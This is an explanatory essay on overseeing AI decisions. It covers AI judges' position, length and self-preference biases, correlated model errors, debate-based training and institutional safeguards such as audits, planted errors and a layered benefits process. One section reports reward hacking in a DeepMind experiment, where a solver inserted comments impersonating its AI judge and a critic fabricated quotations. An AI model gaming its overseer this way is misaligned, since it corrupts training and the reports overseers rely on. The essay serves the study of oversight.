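This may explain why quoted evidence helped new raters more than verdicts did. The raters still reached their own conclusions, so they could be right where the AI was wrong. Debate might work for the same reason, but Carro and colleagues' results can't confirm it. AI models could already answer most of the questions, so the experiment gave people few AI errors to correct. If both debaters misunderstood a subject in the same way, they might both miss the argument that the judge needed.

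Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. This brought no clear benefit in the heart-sound experiment, but an organisation could also keep the first answer alongside the final one, and have a second person review cases where someone switched to agree with the AI. That would preserve the person's independent view, though it would take more work.

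They also recommend testing these forms of help on wrong answers that the AI gives with high confidence, which routing may never send to a person. To find them, an organisation has to check some of the cases it would normally leave to the AI. In Jain and colleagues' data, a random sample of 100 high-confidence verdicts would have contained about eight errors.

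## Would AI systems oversee better without people?

When an AI is more accurate than the people checking it, their corrections can make its output worse. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI was more accurate than the raters. Sending unaided raters only the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest improved the result by less than two points.

AI judges, which are language models that score or compare other models' outputs, are also much faster and cheaper than people. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. Each pair took an average of 12 minutes at about $25 an hour, or roughly 440 hours and $11,000 in total. An AI judge can compare that many pairs in less than a day.

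People are inconsistent too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers judged 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only 66.5% of them. People may also tire, as Anthropic's testers seemed to when they approved long runs of requests, whereas an automated check can assess each request independently of earlier ones.

### Who has the last word in the cockpit

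Aircraft designers have long had to decide whether pilots or computers should have final authority. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the flight computers normally block any command that would stall the aircraft or bank it more than 67 degrees. Boeing's 777 resists such commands, but a pilot can override it by applying enough force to the controls.

Accidents have exposed weaknesses in both approaches. In 2008, faulty sensor data led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down in mid-flight. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first, and the drop injured more than 100 people. The following year, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable speed data, the computers turned off stall protection, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board.

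The power to override an automated system doesn't always help. Pilots of Boeing's 737 Max could counteract or switch off a system that pushed the nose down. But when faulty sensor readings triggered it on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, neither crew regained control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Airbus could let computers overrule pilots because engineers know from physics and flight tests when a wing will stall. The computers still enforce only a few limits, and the pilots decide where to fly. The comparison supports giving an AI the final decision where the standard is this precise and the AI has reliable data, but few of the decisions overseers review meet these conditions.

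### Biases of AI judges

Researchers can catch some of an AI judge's mistakes without knowing the right answers. If the judge picks the first of two answers, and again picks the first after researchers swap the answers, one of its verdicts must be wrong unless the two are equally good.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on four AI judges comparing summaries of 200 science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. The summaries were very similar, so the judges may have relied on position when they found little difference in quality. In Awuni and colleagues' study of four older families of open models, 55.4% of verdicts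 reversed. Verdicts decided by independent coin tosses would reverse only half the time, so position must have influenced the models' verdicts.

Length also affects AI judges' choices. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. That fell to 57% after the researchers made the summaries almost equal in length. People have a similar preference, which may be partly justified because longer answers can contain more. But ten of the twelve AI judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer answers more often than people did. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a Claude model tended to prefer shorter answers when the extra length was padding.

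Organisations can reduce these biases. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, letting the judges declare a tie and making them reflect on each criterion cut order-related disagreement by 44% to 65%. An organisation could also run every comparison in both orders and distrust the verdicts that change. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed matched the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time, but those that stayed the same matched it only 60% to 69% of the time, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge is right.

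AI judges may also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests and compared their answers with the actual results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code written by an unrelated model. On a set of medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

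A judge may seem to prefer its own answers because it is bad at judging answers to questions it gets wrong, rather than because it recognises and favours its own writing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how judges treated their own wrong answers with how they treated other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

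Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same model's answers, so the quality of the answers could not explain the differences. Judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. But Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model they tested as both writer and judge.

Whatever the cause, a model is a poor checker of its own work if it lets through the mistakes it is most likely to make. Most of the judges in these studies are at least a year old, and newer ones may be less biased. But more capable judges might not be more independent of the models they check.

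### Mistakes that models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

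All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI judges could miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. However, the evidence is correlational, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

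*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. A model that judges others by its own answers will mark such a shared mistake as correct, and will mark a better model's correct answer as wrong when its own answer differs. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, which is a serious problem if an older model has to oversee a newer one.

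Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators supplied between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

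Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagreed about many of the sentences. Some of the shared errors may therefore be cases where AI systems consistently read an ambiguous sentence the same way. Panels can also be useful even when their judges' errors overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judging set-ups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each individual judge.

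Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and AI systems built specifically for such decisions made many of the same mistakes. The overlap remained with the vendors' more advanced models. In Shi and colleagues' study, people's mistakes overlapped only partly with Claude Sonnet's, which is a reason to keep some people involved even if they are less accurate.

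### Training with an AI judge

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the ratings that people supply in RLHF. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether adding an opponent would protect the judge from being exploited.

They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed the same throughout. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and its reward was the share of votes against the solution. The same model learned to be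 both solver and critic.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model directly on the right answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the right answers. More importantly, the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak when it trained with a critic. Without one, accuracy fell after the peak while reward kept rising, so a developer without the right answers would not know when to stop training.

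The solver trained without a critic learned crude tricks, declaring problems flawed and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

However, debate did not make the judge reliable. In early experiments, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited their length. This limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Critics still learned to quibble over ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply helped.

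In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the known correct answer. The critic improved only slowly, so the judge could be hard to correct even when the critic had an incentive to be honest. All of these results come from mathematics problems with a definite answer, and debate may work less well on the questions where developers need it most.

### Who checks the checker?

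If a second AI checks the first, someone has to establish that the second is reliable. A third AI could test it, but then the third needs testing too. The chain has to end in something people have other grounds to trust. This can be a proof checker in mathematics or the observed weather for a forecast, and for an appeal ruling it is usually human judgement.

This argument doesn't show that people must review every case. They could instead validate the AI checker on a sample, and spend hours on each case rather than minutes. If the checker makes no mistakes in a random sample of n cases, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it errs in fewer than 1% of cases takes 300 cases without a mistake. If each case takes 12 minutes, that is 60 hours of work. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases and 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's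 time, which a large company could easily afford.

The calculation assumes that people judge the sample correctly. Suppose they and the AI checker make the same mistake in 3% of cases. They will agree on those cases, so even a larger sample won't reveal the problem. Giving people more time may prevent some of these mistakes but won't remove a shared bias.

The sample also has to resemble later cases. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment, the judge never changed but became less accurate as the solver learned to exploit it. A test at the start of training would not have shown this, so people would need to keep sampling. Kim and colleagues add that a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging, and recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

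An AI judge may not save much of this work. Kohli describes a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge measures the accuracy of a model at least as capable as itself, it can at most halve the number of correct human labels needed, even with the best correction for the judge's biases.

Checking only the cases on which several AI judges disagree saves time, but it misses the errors that all the judges make. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong.

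Sampling therefore works well when mistakes are tolerable, cases change slowly and careful people can recognise a right answer. Fact-checking may meet these conditions. Sampling protects much less well against a rare disaster, or against an AI that behaves differently once it has found a weakness in its checker. Human overseers need testing too, so the need to check the checker doesn't by itself favour people over AI. But if people are removed from individual decisions, they still have to validate whatever replaces them.

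### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if careful sampling showed that an AI decides Nevada's unemployment appeals more accurately than the referees do, there could still be good reasons to have a referee decide.

One reason to keep people involved is legitimacy. The state has given the power to decide appeals to officials who answer, through the agency, to an elected government. A claimant who loses has some reason to accept the result because the public authorised the procedure and can change it. Another reason is accountability, since a referee can be questioned, disciplined or dismissed, while an AI has no job to lose. The claimant may also be entitled to put their case to someone who understands what losing the money would mean and has to respond to their reasons. The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't depend on the person being more accurate than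 the machine.

However, a referee who signs without reading serves none of these purposes. The AI exercises a power that the state gave to an official, nobody has considered the claimant's argument, and the referee may take the blame for a decision they didn't really make. This could be worse than open automation, because the signature hides the fact that the AI decided.

The objection is sound against token oversight, but it doesn't show that a human referee must be more accurate than the AI. A conscientious referee who is wrong slightly more often can still listen to the claimant, give reasons and answer for the result. These arguments for human oversight hold only if the referee considers the case and has the power to decide it.

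Keeping that person means accepting more errors when the AI is more accurate. If referees wrongly denied benefits to 60 people in every 1,000 and the AI to 40, having referees decide would deny 20 more people money they were owed. Their interests count as well. Many people might accept a higher risk of error to have a person hear a case about their livelihood, but few would want a less safe aircraft so that a person could fly it.

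Oversight may be legitimate without a person in every case, because elected representatives could authorise the AI, set its limits and withdraw it. But this would do less for a claimant who wants a person to listen to them.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

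Mills also cited February remarks in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Leaders of rival companies opposed a handover, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball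 Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people shared this view because it seemed inevitable, not because they thought it good.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he argued that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to decide for themselves. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his previous remarks.

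The distinction between doing a task and governing is useful, but oversight can involve both. Checking a draft ruling on benefits is a task, while deciding who receives them is a small part of governing. If an AI checks the ruling and nobody reviews it afterward, the AI is also deciding who receives benefits.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The accusation has some merit, since OpenAI already uses an AI to approve some actions that once needed a user's permission, but Anthropic does the same in Claude Code.

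The companies' stated positions are closer to each other than the argument suggests. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build more powerful AI, because AI's abilities could otherwise grow too fast for people to control or adapt to. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

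## How can institutions allow for fallible overseers?

The people Altman and Amodei want to keep in control of AI will get tired, miss errors and worry about their jobs. Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people have good reason to trust democracies partly because democracies don't depend on trust. Voters can remove politicians, and courts can overrule officials. Laux applies this "institutionalised distrust" to the people who oversee AI, mainly in public bodies.

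### Laux's six principles

Laux condenses twelve features of democracy from Sztompka's work into six principles. The last column shows which cells of the matrix each one addresses.

| Principle | What it means for oversight | Weaknesses it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The agency shows, preferably by testing them, that its overseers are able and motivated to do the job. | Competence and incentives, both degrees |
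| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so a developer can't keep the same one for years. | Second-degree incentives |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together. | Incentives, both degrees; possibly competence |
| Limited competence of institutions | No single body holds all the legal power over oversight. | Second-degree incentives; possibly second-degree competence |
| Justiciability and accountability | People affected by a decision can complain, appeal or sue. | Competence and incentives, both degrees |
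| Transparency | The agency publishes how its oversight works, how overseers did in tests and whether they used AI themselves. | Competence and incentives, both degrees |

Laux is more confident that the principles will improve incentives than that they will improve competence. A group may correct its members' mistakes or reinforce them, and rotation may make auditors worse at their work. An auditor who needs a year to learn a developer's systems and must leave after two spends half the term learning. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of expertise. An agency could also replace half its auditors at a time, so that those who stay can teach the newcomers.

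Limiting an institution's powers can similarly conflict with justification, because it may move decisions from a more expert body to a less expert one. Accountability can also work against good judgement. For example, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit might report whatever an AI flags.

The principles come from democratic theory rather than experiments. The closest test of them is Duflo and colleagues' work in Gujarat, where the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, and the auditors then reported more honestly.

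### Proof before use

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify involving the algorithm in the decision and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. If no such evidence exists, the agency must produce it, for example by running an experiment in which staff make decisions with the algorithm. The public must then be able to review the agency's case, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

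This would reverse the usual burden of proof. Under most current rules, an agency can appoint an overseer and assume the arrangement works. According to a paper published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, Canada requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and Washington State requires human reviewers of facial recognition to have the authority to change a decision. But most rules of this kind assess the algorithm's predictions without accounting for human review.

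Laux said in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that confirming overseers received instructions doesn't show whether the instructions work. Laux would like researchers to test every oversight policy, but accepts that this is slow and expensive.

Amsterdam came close to following Green's advice when it developed an algorithm to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city first ran the algorithm on recent applications and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The algorithm was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. The city reweighted the training data, and most of that gap disappeared.

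From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected algorithm on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but these were barely more likely than before to find a problem. The city abandoned the algorithm that November.

The trial stopped a bad algorithm within months. But the corrected version had looked fair in the earlier test, so a single test before adoption would not have been enough. The city also completely replaced its old process during the trial, so it had no current cases to compare. It treated the investigators' findings as correct, so the trial could not reveal their mistakes.

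### Fairness without an agreed benchmark

Laux supports Green's approach where a workable benchmark exists, such as avoiding deaths and injuries, but points out that fairness has no agreed benchmark. For example, Amsterdam's first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against non-Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch, which suggests bias against Dutch people.

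The city chose to equalise the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This correction widened the gap on the second measure and made the algorithm less fair to full-time parents, a group nobody had tried to protect.

The objection limits what an experiment can prove, but it doesn't defeat Green's proposal. Many of an overseer's mistakes, such as relying on a repealed law, have nothing to do with contested ideas of fairness. To test fairness, an agency can choose a measure beforehand, explain the choice and publish the results on other measures too. The choice is political, which is a good reason for the public approval in Green's second stage. The agency should not reduce the results to a single fairness score, since that would create the illusion of certainty that Laux warns about.

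### When groups judge better than individuals

If three people judge a case independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Voting strengthens whichever tendency the individuals already have, so the majority is right 78% of the time if each person is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

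High average accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a majority vote will improve on a single referee. Suppose three referees are always right on half of their drafts, but right only 40% of the time on the other half, where the AI's argument is persuasive but wrong. Each referee is right 70% of the time overall, but their majority is right only 68% of the time, because the same drafts tend to mislead all of them. If they shared every mistake, the majority would be only as accurate as one referee.

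A group's effect also depends on how many members must object before it overrules the AI. The table uses the earlier example, in which the AI is wrong 10% of the time and each reviewer catches 40% of its errors and overrides 5% of its right answers. It assumes the reviewers judge independently.

| Who must object | Catch rate | False override rate | Change in accuracy | Units saved per 1,000 outputs at ten-to-one costs |
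|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 40% | 5% | −0.5 points | 355 |
| Two out of three | 35% | 0.7% | +2.9 points | about 345 |
| Either of two | 64% | 10% | −2.4 points | about 550 |
| Any of three | 78% | 14% | −5.0 points | about 655 |

A majority vote catches slightly fewer errors than one reviewer but makes the output more accurate, because three people rarely make the same unneeded correction by chance. If missed errors are far more harmful than wrong overrides, letting any one person object is better. Real reviewers read the same draft and have often had the same training, so their results would fall between the first row and the others.

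Adding different kinds of reviewer helps, but some errors may escape all of them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. The study did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate as reviewers are added if any one of them can raise an objection.

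### The two-person rule

The AI Act requires collective decisions in one case. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before an organisation may act on it.

Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to improve accuracy by combining their judgements, and that the law should require a third if accuracy is the aim. That is true of majority voting, but under this rule either person can reject a match. Two independent reviewers who each catch 40% of false matches would together catch 64%. They would also reject about 10% of true matches, compared with 5% for one reviewer, which seems acceptable if a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

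The benefit could easily disappear, though. The Act requires the two people to confirm the match separately, but it doesn't explicitly require the organisation to hide the first person's answer from the second. Each may also rely on the other to be careful. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers. In the example above, if having a partner lowered each person's catch rate from 40% to below about 23%, the pair would catch fewer false matches than one person working alone.

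The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do some of its worst damage in these areas. The rule covers only matches that the system reports, so it does not require anyone to look for people the system failed to recognise.

### Planting errors to measure catch rates

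Outside the laboratory, an organisation can measure catch rates by planting errors, as many airports do. Their software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. Security officers press a button when they suspect something, and the software immediately shows whether it had planted an image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

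However, officers found 79% of the real items in covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022) note that some planted images look artificial. An airport can therefore use scores on planted images to compare officers, but not to estimate how many real bombs they would find.

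Comparing individuals fairly also takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per officer were enough for a rough comparison, provided the images weren't too easy. They recommend a higher standard of reliability if the scores lead to compulsory retraining, and meeting it required 214 images on average. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because officers improved or because they came to recognise the images.

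Benefits agencies could test reviewers by planting errors in AI drafts and removing them before anyone receives a decision. The catch rate would depend heavily on which errors they planted. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. An agency should therefore copy mistakes that its audits have found, including missing documents, since omissions were the hardest errors to catch in Litvak's study. It should also include drafts known to be right so that it can measure how often reviewers wrongly override them, which Buser and colleagues could not do.

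Airports have used planted images for years, so the practice is workable, but Buser and colleagues didn't test Bainbridge's worry that artificial failures would undermine trust. They warn instead that officers may assume a bag is safe once the software reports no planted image, so they want airports to keep running covert tests as well.

### Protected time

Airport security also provides an example of protected time. The EU allows officers to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, to keep their performance from declining. But *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time, so the limit is based on a reasonable guess.

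A limit on continuous work doesn't guarantee enough time for each case. In design workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops didn't measure whether this approach catches more errors. As with routing, an agency that adopts it would still need to sample the remaining cases.

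### Stopping the system

An overseer who can correct only one output at a time may have to correct the same fault every day. The AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an overseer with wider authority, a hospital's clinical lead who suspends an AI for the conditions it misdiagnoses and reports the problem to the supplier.

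Amsterdam's decision to shelve its algorithm shows that an agency can stop a system when the evidence is against it. It is less clear how well individual overseers would use that power. If one caseworker could halt an entire benefits system, a mistake might delay payments to thousands of people, and most caseworkers would probably be afraid to do it. Letting them suspend the AI for one type of case, while a separate team investigates, would make speaking up less risky.

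That team would belong to Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer, which needs different information from the real-time layer. Suppose a tool's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. At the higher rate, a referee who reads ten drafts a week still has a 35% chance of seeing no errors in a given week, and so may not notice the change. In a sample of 1,000 drafts, the number of errors would rise from about 50 to about 100, a much larger increase than chance would explain.

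Allegheny's screeners corrected scores without finding the fault behind them, so an agency needs both layers. Applying their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis helped Gaube and colleagues find gaps in responsibility, but they have not tested whether separating the layers prevents more harm.

### A worked arrangement for benefit decisions

American states already use part of a layered system for SNAP, the federal food-benefit programme. Each month they draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, and state auditors re-examine the files and interview the recipients again. In some states, experienced staff also check selected applications before payment.

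*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used a simulation to test whether AI could lower the cost of the checks before payment. A statistical model ranked cases by risk, and a hypothetical AI pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies. Using the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as using both. But the simulation assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors the AI flagged. That is well above the catch rates in most experiments, although checking a specific discrepancy should be easier than finding one. The AI also couldn't flag a job that an applicant had never mentioned.

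An agency that uses AI to help decide 100,000 benefit applications a year could combine the methods discussed so far as follows. The numbers are invented.

The AI may approve a full benefit on its own if its confidence is high and the file contains every required document. Suppose 55,000 applications qualify. The AI may never refuse or reduce a benefit or accuse anyone of fraud. If it wrongly approves an honest application, the agency doesn't reclaim the money, so that families don't pay for its mistakes as they did in the Netherlands.

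**Cases a person judges first.** Caseworkers decide another 40,000 applications, including every one the AI would refuse. They see the file, relevant quotations from it and a list of missing documents, but not the AI's verdict or confidence. They have no daily quota. After they record a decision, the software compares it with the AI's. If the two differ, a second caseworker decides without knowing which answer came from the AI.

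The agency randomly selects the remaining 5,000 applications before the AI processes them, and caseworkers decide them without AI. This gives the agency the comparison group that Amsterdam lacked.

**Measuring the catch rate.** Each year, the agency adds 2,400 old applications with known answers to the caseworkers' queue. In half of them, it makes the AI's verdict wrong and sometimes leaves important evidence out of the quotations. The catch rate is the share of these wrong verdicts that the final decision rejects. With 1,200 wrong verdicts, the agency can estimate the office's catch rate to within about three percentage points. If the office has 40 caseworkers, each sees only about 30 of these verdicts a year, which is too few to judge individuals fairly.

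A separate public body assigns outside auditors at random, pays them from a central fund and replaces half of them each year. The auditors thoroughly reinvestigate 1,000 AI-assisted decisions and 1,000 from the comparison group, without knowing which group each decision came from. The audits include refusals, which the SNAP sample of recipients leaves out. A second team repeats some of the audits.

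Caseworkers can suspend the AI for one type of case. The agency must stop using it entirely if the audited error rate is more than two percentage points higher with AI than without it, if differences between groups exceed a limit that elected representatives set in advance, or if the catch rate stays below 50% for a year. The two-point threshold is roughly the smallest difference that audits of this size can distinguish from chance if about 5% of decisions are wrong.

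These safeguards would use up much of the time that the AI saves. If a decision normally takes 20 minutes, automatic approvals save about 18,000 hours a year. The audits take 8,000 hours, at four hours each. The test cases take another 800, and second opinions take about 1,300 if caseworkers and the AI disagree on one case in ten. The agency would keep less than half of the apparent saving.

The evidence for the parts varies widely:

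| Part of the arrangement | Tested or conjecture? |
|---|---|
| Letting the AI decide when its confidence is high | Tested. Routing by confidence helped in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, but on average not in Shi and colleagues' wider tests. |
| Showing evidence without a verdict | Tested. It helped new fact-checkers, but practised ones gained little. |
| Recording a decision before seeing the AI's | Tested, with no clear benefit for doctors judging heart sounds. |
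| A second caseworker who doesn't know which answer is the AI's | Conjecture |
| Planted errors | Tested at airports; conjecture for benefit decisions |
| Randomly assigned, centrally paid auditors | Tested on pollution, together with repeat measurements; conjecture for AI |
| No quotas, and power to suspend the AI for some cases | Conjecture |
| The exact limits that end the AI's use | Conjecture |

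Nobody has tested the whole combination, so under Green's proposal the agency would have to try it in a few offices first. During the trial, a person would confirm the AI's approvals before they took effect. If the caseworkers in the comparison group did just as well at a similar cost, the agency would have no good reason to adopt the AI.
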